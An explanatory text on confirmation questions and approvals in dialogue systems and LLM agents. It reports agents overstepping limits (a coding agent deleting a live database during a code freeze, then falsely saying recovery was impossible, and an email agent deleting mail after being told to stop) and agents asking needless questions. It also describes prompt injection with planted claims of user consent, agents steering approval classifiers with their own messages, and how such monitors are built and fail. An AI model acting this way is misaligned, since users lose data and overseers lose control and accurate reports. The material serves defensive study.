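The value of q depends on how people react when a system confirms something false. Krahmer and colleagues asked 20 people to telephone two Dutch timetable systems and look up three journeys on each. One system confirmed details mostly implicitly, and the other only explicitly. The researchers analysed 443 confirmations and the replies. In 145 cases the system had misheard something or made a wrong assumption, such as that the traveller wanted to leave that day.

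| Reply | Correct explicit confirmation | Wrong explicit confirmation | Wrong implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained "yes" or an equivalent | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Contained "no" or an equivalent | 0% | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Corrected a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 92.3% |

When an explicit confirmation question was wrong, many people gave the right information without saying no. Some began with "yes" because part of the question was correct, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". Wrong implicit confirmations took more work to correct. Replies to them averaged 7.1 words, compared with 3.2 when the confirmation was correct. There were only 29 wrong implicit confirmations, so the percentages for them are rough.

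When a system explicitly asked users to confirm something it had gotten wrong, listening only for "no" would have missed more than 40% of the errors. Treating every reply without a clear "yes" as a sign of an error caught 94% of them, and 88% of the replies flagged this way did follow an error.

But these results do not give a value for q. Krahmer and colleagues had set aside 44 other replies, including those in which the user accepted a wrong result, deliberately or by accident. They later trained a program to detect errors from hand-labelled features of all 487 questions and replies. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 68.2% for always guessing that there was no error. But they counted accepted wrong results as no error, so the program's accuracy does not measure how well it catches a mistaken yes.

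Bohus repeated the analysis with RoomLine and this time counted the errors that users let pass. RoomLine made 279 wrong explicit confirmations. About 1% of the replies contained a yes and 72% contained a no. Users did not try to correct 10% of these errors, mostly because they were trying to change the subject. They did not immediately correct 118 of the 229 wrong implicit confirmations (51.5%).

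RoomLine's users seem to have chosen which errors to correct. If the system wrongly recorded that they wanted a whiteboard, they could ignore the error and still get a suitable room. They later corrected 49 of the 118 errors, and 47 of those 49 mattered to the booking. Only 14 errors that mattered went uncorrected for the whole session, about 6% of the wrong implicit confirmations.

The value of q therefore depends on what the system accepts as agreement. For RoomLine's explicit questions, q was about 1% if only a yes counted as agreement, and 10% if any failure to object counted. After an implicit confirmation, RoomLine assumed agreement unless it detected an objection or a new value, and it raised its confidence in the detail to 0.95. This could raise the score of an error that the user had ignored. RoomLine's paid participants also had good reason to listen, and distracted users might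 well agree to more errors.

When the system explicitly asked users to confirm something wrong, 72% of their replies contained a "no", but the recogniser's output contained one in only 61%. Bohus explains that the recogniser sometimes turned "yes" and "no" into similar-sounding words, such as "this" and "small". Users also gave new details, such as a place, in 18% of their replies to confirmations, according to Stoyanchev's lecture *Error Handling in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2012). When a bus information system asked whether "leaving from Robinson" was correct, one caller answered "from Polish Hill". A system that expected only yes or no would have missed the correction.

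### Fewer and better questions

One request often contains several details, and a single score for the whole request forces the system to accept, confirm or reject them together. Komatani and Kawahara (2000), in *Flexible Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Management using Concept-Level Confidence Measures of Speech Recognizer*, scored each important word separately. Their recogniser produced its ten best guesses at a sentence, each with a probability. The confidence in a word was the sum of the probabilities of the guesses that contained it:

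confidence in word w = sum of pᵢ over all guesses i that contain w

When a user asked for hotels with a restaurant, all ten guesses contained "restaurant", so the word scored 1. Place names that the user had not mentioned appeared in only some guesses, and none scored above 0.33. The system could accept "restaurant" and discard the place names without asking the user.

Komatani and Kawahara tested a hotel search system on 705 utterances from 24 new users. The system accepted words with confidence scores above 0.9, asked the user to confirm those between 0.6 and 0.9, and rejected the rest. They added two error rates: the share of accepted words that were wrong, and the share of correct words that the system failed to obtain. The total was 51.5 points when the system used only the recogniser's top guess, 46.1 when it also rejected doubtful words, and 40.0 when it could ask about them. The measured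 gain from asking is probably too high, because they assumed that the system would get the right answer to every confirmation and chose the thresholds using the same recordings.

The experiment also shows that a system can easily ask too many questions. Without the lower threshold, the system would have asked 400 questions, 332 of them about words it had got wrong. The lower threshold reduced this to 102 questions, 53 of them about wrong words, but it also made the system reject 19 correct words. Asking about a wrong word can prevent an error, but so can discarding it, which doesn't require the user to say no.

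Litman and Pan's TOOT system varied how much it checked during a call. It began with an open question and confirmed nothing until it was ready to search. After four turns from the caller, it checked the speech recogniser's scores. If more than 3% of the turns seemed to contain an error, which with four turns meant one, it added implicit confirmation. If the trouble continued, it asked for one detail at a time and confirmed each answer explicitly. In one call, TOOT misrecognised New York as Washington and later as Chicago. After switching to the most cautious setting, it got all four details right.

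Six newcomers each carried out four tasks with this adaptive version, and six others did the same with a version that never changed. A task scored 1 if the user found both the departure time and the travel time, and 0.5 if the user found only one. The average score was 0.65 with the adaptive version and 0.23 with the fixed one. Even with its extra questions, the adaptive version averaged 13.7 turns per call, compared with 17.4 for the fixed one, although that difference could be due to chance.

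The gain may not have come from confirmation, because TOOT also changed how it asked for information. The fixed version was also easy to beat, since it used the least cautious setting throughout. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), an earlier study by Litman and Pan with 20 users and 80 dialogues, let some callers change TOOT's settings themselves. An always-cautious version matched one that began with open questions and let callers adjust it, in both task success and user satisfaction. For newcomers, always asking may work as well as adapting. Litman and Pan suspected that experienced callers would have liked the always-cautious version less.

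A designer could also have the system confirm all the details together at the end. The Dutch timetable systems needed up to six details for a journey. If each is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, all six are right with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. With A = 5, six separate questions total 30, while one question about the whole journey totals little more than 5. But a "no" to the combined question does not show which detail is wrong. TOOT went back to "How may I help you?" when a caller told it not to search.

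None of these experiments measured whether people who hear too many needless questions start to say yes without listening. If they do, each extra question raises q for all the others, in addition to taking a few seconds.

### The message Alexa sent in 2018

In May 2018, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, had recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors at their home in Portland, Oregon. The speaker had sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle, who then phoned the family.

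According to Amazon, the speaker woke when it heard a word that sounded like "Alexa" and interpreted the conversation as a request to send a message. Alexa asked "To whom?" and matched something in the conversation to a name in the family's contacts. It asked whether that name was right, and misheard more of the conversation as "right". The wife, whom the station called Danielle, said the device had given no audible warning, while Amazon said the device had spoken aloud twice. Both accounts could be true if the couple did not hear it.

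Amazon called the Portland incident extremely rare, but WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* notes that a man in North Carolina had reported the year before that his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent. GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident* reports that two US senators, Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, wrote to Amazon that they feared the Portland device had "performed precisely how it was designed".

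Much of the design was sound. Nobody can take back a message that somebody else has heard, and Alexa asked an explicit question before sending it. It also waited for a positive answer rather than treating silence as agreement. But q, as defined above, is the chance that a user wrongly says yes, so it doesn't cover the Portland case, where no user answered. The couple had not even noticed that Alexa had spoken. A word that sounded like "right" could not make up for their lack of attention, which Clark and Brennan treat as the most basic evidence of understanding.

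Amazon also called the string of events unlikely. Its account contains four mishearings: the wake word, the request, the name and the confirmation. If each had a chance of one in a hundred and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 100 million times. But the probability of a chain of errors is

P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) × P(E₄ | E₁, E₂, E₃)

where each term is the chance of an error given the errors before it. In Portland, all four had a common cause, which was that two people were talking near a microphone without knowing that it was listening. If the first error still had a chance of one in a hundred, but each later one then had an even chance, the whole chain would occur once in 800 times. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the assumption of independence.

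Alexa's questions may even have made the later errors more likely. Komatani and Kawahara point out that when a system asks for a particular item, the recogniser can narrow the range of words it tries to match. This improves recognition if somebody is answering, but if nobody is, the recogniser may match unrelated speech to one of the few expected answers. Amazon did not say in its statement whether this happened in Portland.

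Errors also cluster when people do answer. Krahmer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Levow in which the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after an error. They suggest that people who notice a mistake start to speak with exaggerated clarity, which recognisers handle badly. If these rates held throughout a call, about 22% of utterances would contain an error. Three errors in a row would occur about 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% if errors were independent at the same overall rate. The answer to a confirmation question is therefore most likely to be misheard just after a recognition error, when the confirmation is needed.

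Asking a second question through the same microphone would therefore add less protection than it would if the two checks were independent. A button on the owner's phone would have been a better check, because background conversation could not trigger it. Pressing a button is less convenient than speaking, so A would be higher, but for a private recording W is probably high enough to justify it. Amazon offered Danielle the simpler remedy of switching off messaging on her devices while leaving her home controls working.

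## Approval before consequential actions by LLM agents

In older systems such as RoomLine, developers wrote the confirmation question into the procedure, so the system could not skip a question its rules called for, though it could misrecognize the answer. LLM agents are much better at interpreting the answer, but in many products the model also controls whether the question is asked. Developers can put the request for approval in the model's prompt, in its training, or in separate software that holds a tool call until a person approves it.

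### One refund, three designs

Suppose a customer recently bought a $40 lamp and a $400 chair and wants a refund for the lamp. The agent picks the wrong order number and is about to refund the chair.

A developer can put the approval rule in the prompt, telling the agent to state the details and get a yes before it uses the refund tool. If the model follows the rule, the customer hears "$400 for the chair" and can object. If the model overlooks the rule, or takes the original request as approval, the shop pays out $400 without confirming the details. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator had such a rule. Its system prompt, which Willison quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, told the model to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

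The developer can train the model to ask for approval before such actions, so that this behavior does not depend on one sentence in a prompt. Training may make the model ask more reliably, but if it doesn't ask, nothing else stops the refund.

When software handles approval, the agent's call to the refund tool goes to a separate program, which shows the customer the order and the amount and runs the tool only after the customer agrees. The model cannot skip this step. The program can also copy the amount it shows from the tool call. In the other two designs, the model writes the question and the tool call separately, so it could ask about the lamp and then refund the chair. Approval in software still fails if the customer agrees without reading, and it protects only the tools for which the developer remembered to require it.

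### The rule that tau-bench does not score

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of customer-service agents, an LLM agent works for an invented shop or airline while another LLM plays the customer. Before changing any record, the shop's agent must "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the customer any required information, so, as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can process a return without asking and still pass.

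They sorted 36 failures by GPT-4o into wrong details or information (55%), wrong decisions (25%) and requests only partly carried out (19%). Skipped confirmation is not a category and could hardly be one, because failing to ask the user for approval does not by itself make the final database wrong. This scoring is lenient in other ways too. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

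A successor, τ²-bench, added a telecoms company whose customers have their own tools (*DuplexWorld*, 2026). *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the 278 tasks in τ²-bench into phone calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions from the simulated callers. In a sample of 91 failed calls, the researchers attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller. But the voice version also scores success by the final database, so an agent that changes an order without asking can pass that version too.

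Researchers have since checked such conversations for broken rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of task. The models were GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and GPT-5 also served as the judge. These figures include many violations unrelated to confirmation, such as misstated policies and unanswered questions. Some violations in such audits are trivial. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a run that lost marks partly because the agent remarked that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audits 1,368 runs in the shop and mentions only two with full marks in which the agent changed an address without first getting confirmation.

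### How often agents skip the question

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report a much higher rate in *NOMOS*, which describes a software gate they built for τ²-bench. Their agent ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes to airline records and 30.8% of its changes to the shop's records broke at least one of the rules the researchers checked.

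The gate checks each tool call against rules that an LLM has extracted from the written policy. It keeps its own record of events, drawn only from tool results and the customer's messages. Each yes from the customer authorizes only one change. If the gate blocks a call, it returns the applicable rule to the agent, which can then ask the customer and try again. With the gate, the violation rates fell to 2.6% for the airline and 6.9% for the shop. Missing confirmation accounted for 61% of the 226 calls it blocked at the airline and 84% of the 208 it blocked at the shop.

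These are shares of blocked calls, not failed tasks, and an agent may attempt the same call several times. They also depend on a strict reading of the policy. If one yes may cover several changes the agent announced together, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. Many of the violations were therefore second changes made on a single yes, which some customers would be happy with. Leading models probably skip confirmation less often than this small one.

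The gate did not noticeably worsen the agent's performance. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% at the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% at the shop, and both differences could be due to chance. Extracting the rules was harder. One draft rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status, and another blocked the tools that verify a customer's identity, which would have stopped every conversation at the start. Automatic checks caught both errors but missed a gap in the shop's final rules, which did not require confirmation for one tool that changes addresses. Calls to that tool accounted for nine of the 40 remaining violations.

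Stronger models also act when they should ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Some requests were ambiguous, such as one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. The prompt told the models to ask in such cases instead of guessing, but in 38.8% of the runs they made a change first. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 20.0% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 62.2%.

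The researchers then tried two additional instructions on 115 of the harder tasks. The first required the model to list every intended change before making any. The second required it to stop and ask before contacting an outsider or changing anything the user hadn't named. The figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Unauthorised changes: no extra rule | List first | Ask first | Completed: no extra rule | List first | Ask first |
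|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 95.7 | 91.3 | 79.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 93.9 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 84.3 |

An instruction to ask thus prevented more than half of the unauthorised changes, but far from all of them. The large drop in completed tasks probably overstates how many would go unfinished in real use. No simulated user could reply, so a run ended when the model asked a question, and the task counted as incomplete. In real use, most users would have said yes and the work would have continued.

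Needless questions are still a drawback, and cautious models produce more of them. Across all unambiguous tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped with an unnecessary question in 17.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the lowest overall rate of unauthorised changes, 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Confirmation rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports tests of an agent trained to ask for confirmation. OpenAI first ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then tested the agent with its safeguards on 607 tasks that called for confirmation, and the agent asked for it in 92% of cases on average.

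A later version of Operator, built on the model o3, scored 94% on the same test, and OpenAI reported that it asked before every financial transaction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91.0% for Operator's successor. The rate was at least 99.9% for critical actions, a category that covers payments, changes to who can open a document, and high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because, it says, many of the apparent failures resulted from flaws in the test.

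These figures measure recall, the share of necessary questions that the agent asked. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so readers also need to know how often the agent asked needlessly. Besides asking questions, OpenAI's Operator refused some tasks, including bank transfers, and paused on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user stopped watching.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Whether they do depends on the user as well as the agent. If c is the share of risky actions about which the agent asks, and q is again the chance of a wrong yes, then

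share of errors that get through = 1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about a mistaken action as about a correct one. With c = 0.92, a 90% reduction requires q to be about 0.02, so users would have to catch 98% of the errors they were asked about. RoomLine's users avoided saying yes to a wrong question about that often, but they had only a few short questions to answer.

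### Two deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but a rollback recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything.

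In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, deleted emails without its user's approval. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued after Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer. Yue said the inbox was so large that the software summarised the earlier conversation and left out the instruction to wait.

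Both stories come mainly from what the users posted online, and an agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence. But in both cases the requirement for approval existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin's agent had the instruction and acted against it, while Yue's had apparently lost it. A program that blocked deletions until the user clicked to approve them would have stopped both agents, provided that Lemkin and Yue read each request before approving it.

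### When people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying attention to what they approve.

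A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of commands if 97% of them are harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions, each with one permission prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

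The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot be the main problem, since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have brought the habit from other software. They may also have cared less than usual because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so the exact figure may not apply to people protecting their own systems. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when it can work longer without interruption. Even so, the figure would have to be wrong by a very large margin for these prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

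If q is 0.864, as in this experiment, an agent that asks for approval 92% of the time lets through 87.5% of its errors, and a software gate that always asks lets through 86.4%. When people approve nearly everything, using a software gate instead of training the agent to ask hardly helps, even though the gate works as designed.

Users also bypass approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

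Anthropic responded by automating most approvals. In its auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead, and a separate classifier model checks the rest. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reviews the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to step in. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

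The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It did worse on real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in that test. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

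Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Consent the user never gave

A telephone system could receive a yes only over the phone line, as speech or a key press. Even in Portland, where Alexa mistook a stray word for agreement, the word came from a person in the room. An LLM agent reads the user's messages, web pages, tool results and its own earlier writing as one long text, with markers showing where each part came from. It can therefore read that the user has agreed in text the user didn't write.

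An attacker can plant such a statement. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on simulated banking tasks in which a document or message contained hidden instructions to send money to the attacker. In one version, the planted text also claimed that the account holder had requested and approved the payment. Without the gate, the attacks succeeded in 35% to 47% of runs, depending on the version. With the gate, none succeeded, because the gate does not treat a claim in a document as a message from the user. In 4.9% of the runs with the false claim, the agent still sent an unwanted payment to a previous payee, which the bank's policy allowed.

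The gate also blocked legitimate actions. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill, the gate blocked the payment because it could not distinguish a real bill from a forged one. In some other kinds of work where agents normally act on what they read, the gate reduced task completion by up to 76 percentage points.

An agent can also mislead a checker with its own words. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its classifier reads, so that claims such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier" cannot affect the classifier's decision. It was worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the tool results. When one agent delegates work to another, its instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the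 handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

Removing false sources of consent still leaves the classifier to judge what a user's genuine message permits. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user wrote "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrote the project's shared history, which the user had not asked for.

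In speech, a sign of listening can also sound like approval. In a sample call from Ray and colleagues, the customer says "mm-hmm" just as the agent begins to ask whether to exchange a puzzle. The agent correctly treats this as a sign of listening and finishes the question. If it had taken the sound as a yes, it would have treated the customer as agreeing to a question they had not yet heard. Voice agents often get such moments wrong. OpenAI's voice agent scored only 6% on the benchmark's measure of selectivity, which covers how well an agent ignores sounds and remarks that don't call for a response.

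### Fewer questions

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more when asked about what the agent intends to do than when asked about a single command. Plans also come up less often, and they are easier to judge because they describe the purpose of the work as well as its steps.

A filter can make the remaining questions more worth reading. Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If the user must approve every action, only 100 of the 100,000 questions concern dangerous ones. If a classifier with the error rates that Anthropic measured selects which actions need approval, it flags 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. The user then gets about 483 questions, and about one in six concerns a real danger. The other 17 dangerous actions go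 ahead without a question. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, a person who reviewed everything would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous actions. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would need to stop just 15 of the 83 to do better.

The main argument against asking less is that early or general approval leaves the details open. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted shared copies on a remote server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A plan that only repeated the request would not have shown which copies the agent intended to delete. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, listing the intended changes prevented fewer unauthorised ones than stopping to ask, and for two of the three models the improvement could be due to chance.

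The 39% rejection rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, since users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a harmful step hidden in a plan, so it is unclear whether people would catch such a step more often than a harmful command. And someone has to choose which actions need approval. If they wrongly leave one out, as with the shop's address tool, users get no chance to object.

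On balance, the measurements support asking fewer questions, because the alternative in practice is asking many that people barely read. Operator's prompt required it to work without interruption up to the last step before an external effect, then ask once, which seems reasonable. The question should include the details that could be wrong. Operator's own example left out the number of emails when it asked a user whether to delete "all the emails" under a label.

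### Making actions reversible

Developers can also make errors less harmful instead of trying to prevent them. Under the cost rule for older systems, an action is less often worth asking about if the user can easily undo it. Claude Code already lets edits inside a project's folder skip the classifier, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions of files.

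Asking for approval helps only if the user notices the problem beforehand, from a brief description, while trying to get something else done. With an undo function, the user can notice it afterwards, when the result is visible and often obviously wrong. Eight of Operator's 13 errors (62%) were easy to reverse, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different, but it suggests that for ordinary mistakes a good undo function may prevent more lasting harm than asking for approval.

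A rollback saved Lemkin's database after every instruction to ask for approval had failed. The agent's false statement that recovery was impossible could still have led Lemkin to lose the data, so the software should offer undo directly rather than rely on the agent to mention it.

Developers can sometimes make a permanent action reversible for a while. A shop could hold each refund for an hour, and an email program could save an agent's messages as drafts or keep deleted ones in a folder for a month. The delay is a nuisance when the action was right, and it doesn't help if nobody checks before the time runs out. The wrongly dated medication reminder would have been easy to correct, but the user would probably have noticed the error only after missing a dose.

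## When phone systems passed the caller to a person

Most companies that ran a telephone dialogue system also employed people to answer the phone, so the system could usually transfer a caller it couldn't serve. This transfer, called a handoff, could help a caller whom the program had misheard as well as one whose request it had no function for. But each handoff used staff time and often made the caller wait. The program also had to determine when to transfer a caller, although it often couldn't detect that anything was wrong. Most designers based the handoff on a count of failures, while researchers at AT&T and Microsoft tried to predict failures.

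### Three failures in a row

In a common version of the counting rule, the system apologises and repeats the question the first time it fails to understand the caller. After the second failure it gives help, such as examples of what the caller can say. After a third consecutive failure it transfers the call. Any answer the system can interpret resets the count. The limit varied between systems, and some organisations disconnected callers instead of transferring them, according to the trade publication No Jitter. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) describes the usual transfer rules as "ad-hoc".

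Phone systems had good reason to wait for more than one failure before transferring a caller. Levow found a 44% error rate after a previous error. If that rate held from turn to turn, only 0.44², or about 19%, of callers who had one error would have two more in a row. A system that transferred everyone at the first error would therefore transfer many callers it was about to understand.

The rule works badly when every attempt fails for the same reason. A No Jitter writer describes phoning a health insurer with their mother, who was hard of hearing and needed a few seconds to begin each answer. The system repeated its question just as she started to speak, so it could not recognize her account number. It asked for other details, failed in the same way, and only then told them to press zero for a person.

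The rule also counts only the failures that the program detects, so it would not have helped the How May I Help You caller who asked about a bill and ended up placing a call. The caller's silence at the start would have counted as one failure, but the undetected misunderstanding that followed would have reset the count. The system's later trouble with a telephone number would again have counted as one, so the program would never have counted two consecutive failures.

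### Predicting trouble after two exchanges

AT&T could hardly have human agents watch every call to a national service, as they had in the How May I Help You trials, so Walker and colleagues used the trial calls to train a program to recognise failing ones. They counted a call as problematic if it ended in a hang-up, a takeover by an agent or the wrong task. The predictor had to be quick, because 97% of the calls lasted five exchanges or fewer. (An exchange is one turn by the system and one by the caller.)

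For each exchange, the predictor's first classifier estimates whether the system understood the caller, using logged data such as the length of the recording and the confidence scores. A second classifier combines these estimates with the logged data to predict whether the whole call will fail. Both classifiers consist of if-then rules that a learning program derived from past calls. One rule predicts failure if the system seems to have misunderstood the second exchange, has labelled it "dial for me", and has recorded at least 3.12 seconds of audio. Walker and colleagues explain that the system often mistook long utterances for requests to dial a number.

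The predictor was trained on 3,825 calls and tested on the other 867. Predicting success for every call would have been right 67.1% of the time. The predictor was right 69.6% of the time after one exchange and 79.2% after two. After two exchanges, it had found 49.5% of the problematic calls, and 79.7% of its warnings were correct. In 1,000 such calls, about 330 would be problematic. The predictor would catch about 163 of them, miss 167, and give false warnings about 42 calls that the system would have completed.

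Much of the shortfall came from the first stage, which estimated whether the system had understood each exchange. When Walker and colleagues replaced those estimates with human judgements, accuracy after two exchanges rose to 85.7%. A system that reliably detected its own misunderstandings would be much better at deciding when to transfer a call.

### The calls that seemed to go well

The predictor was worst at finding calls in which the system completed the wrong task.

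| How the problematic call ended | Calls in the test | Share the predictor missed |
|---|---|---|
| The system completed the wrong task | 108 | 68.5% |
| A human agent took over | 104 | 41.3% |
| The caller hung up | 73 | 35.6% |

This is probably because the rules mostly rely on signs of poor recognition. A caller who is about to hang up has often had to repeat things, and an agent who takes over has usually noticed some difficulty. When the system assigns the wrong task with high confidence and the caller answers its questions, the log looks much like that of a successful call. Like the three-failure rule, the predictor therefore tends to miss these calls, although it does catch about a third of them.

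Walker and colleagues considered another explanation for the missed wrong-task calls, that the training data contained too few of them. They trained a second predictor on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls, and it missed only 21.3% of the wrong-task calls. They concluded that such calls are not inherently harder to predict than other failures. But the second predictor also gave false warnings on 38.9% of successful calls, compared with 5.9% for the original. Hang-ups were even rarer than wrong-task calls in the test, yet the original predictor found most of them, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

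Whether the second predictor is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If its error rates held in the original test, it would catch 85 of the 108 wrong-task calls instead of 34, but it would needlessly transfer about 226 of the 582 successful calls instead of 34. That is 192 more needless transfers for 51 more catches, or nearly four for each additional catch. The change would be worthwhile only if completing a wrong task did about four times as much harm as a needless transfer. That seems likely if the task is closing an account, and less likely if it is reading out a balance.

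Walker and colleagues call the two costs the "system failure cost" and the "lost automation cost". They treated the two costs as equal in their experiments but expected them to differ between installations. They worked only with recorded calls, so their results don't show how many callers a transfer would have helped.

### Comparing the machine with the queue

A transfer helps less if the caller then waits ten minutes for someone to answer. *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) presents a transfer rule that accounts for the wait. Horvitz and Paek used about a year of logs, covering about 60,000 sessions, from VoiceDialer, which answered directory calls inside Microsoft and tried to match a spoken name to one of more than 20,000 entries. VoiceDialer connected the caller in 45% of sessions. In 25% the caller pressed a key to ask for an operator, and in 13% the caller hung up. VoiceDialer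 transferred another 12% to an operator after too many mistakes, and 6% because it classified the name as not in the directory.

VoiceDialer had a fixed rule that allowed at most four steps or a set number of mistakes. About twice as many callers asked for an operator as were sent to one for reaching the limit on mistakes, which means many callers gave up on the system before reaching that limit.

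Under Horvitz and Paek's rule, the program decides whether to transfer the call each time the caller speaks. One model estimates the probability of each way the call could end, and other models estimate how long the call would last in each case. If an ending involves an operator, the program adds the current wait in the operators' queue. It then averages these times, weighted by probability, and subtracts the time already elapsed to get the expected remaining time if the caller stays with the machine. If this is longer than the wait for an operator, the program transfers the call.

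With only two possible endings, the rule is short enough to write out. Let s be the probability that the machine will succeed, T₁ the remaining time if it does, T₂ the time the caller will spend with it before a transfer if it doesn't, and w the wait for an operator. The program should transfer the call when

sT₁ + (1 − s)(T₂ + w) > w, or equivalently w < T₁ + T₂(1 − s)/s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success would take another 20 seconds and failure another 40. The longest wait at which a transfer still saves time then depends on the machine's chance of success:

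| Chance that the machine succeeds | Transfer if the wait is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 24 seconds |
| 60% | 47 seconds |
| 30% | 113 seconds |

If the chance of success is 60% and the wait for a person is 60 seconds, staying with the machine takes an expected 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (40 + 60) = 52 seconds. That is less than the wait, so the program should keep the call. Suppose the system then mishears the name and the chance of success falls to 30%. The expected time rises to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (40 + 60) = 76 seconds, which is longer than the wait, so the program should transfer the call. If the wait had been only 30 seconds, the program should have transferred the call before the mistake. The number of failures it should tolerate therefore depends on the wait, which a fixed limit can't take into account.

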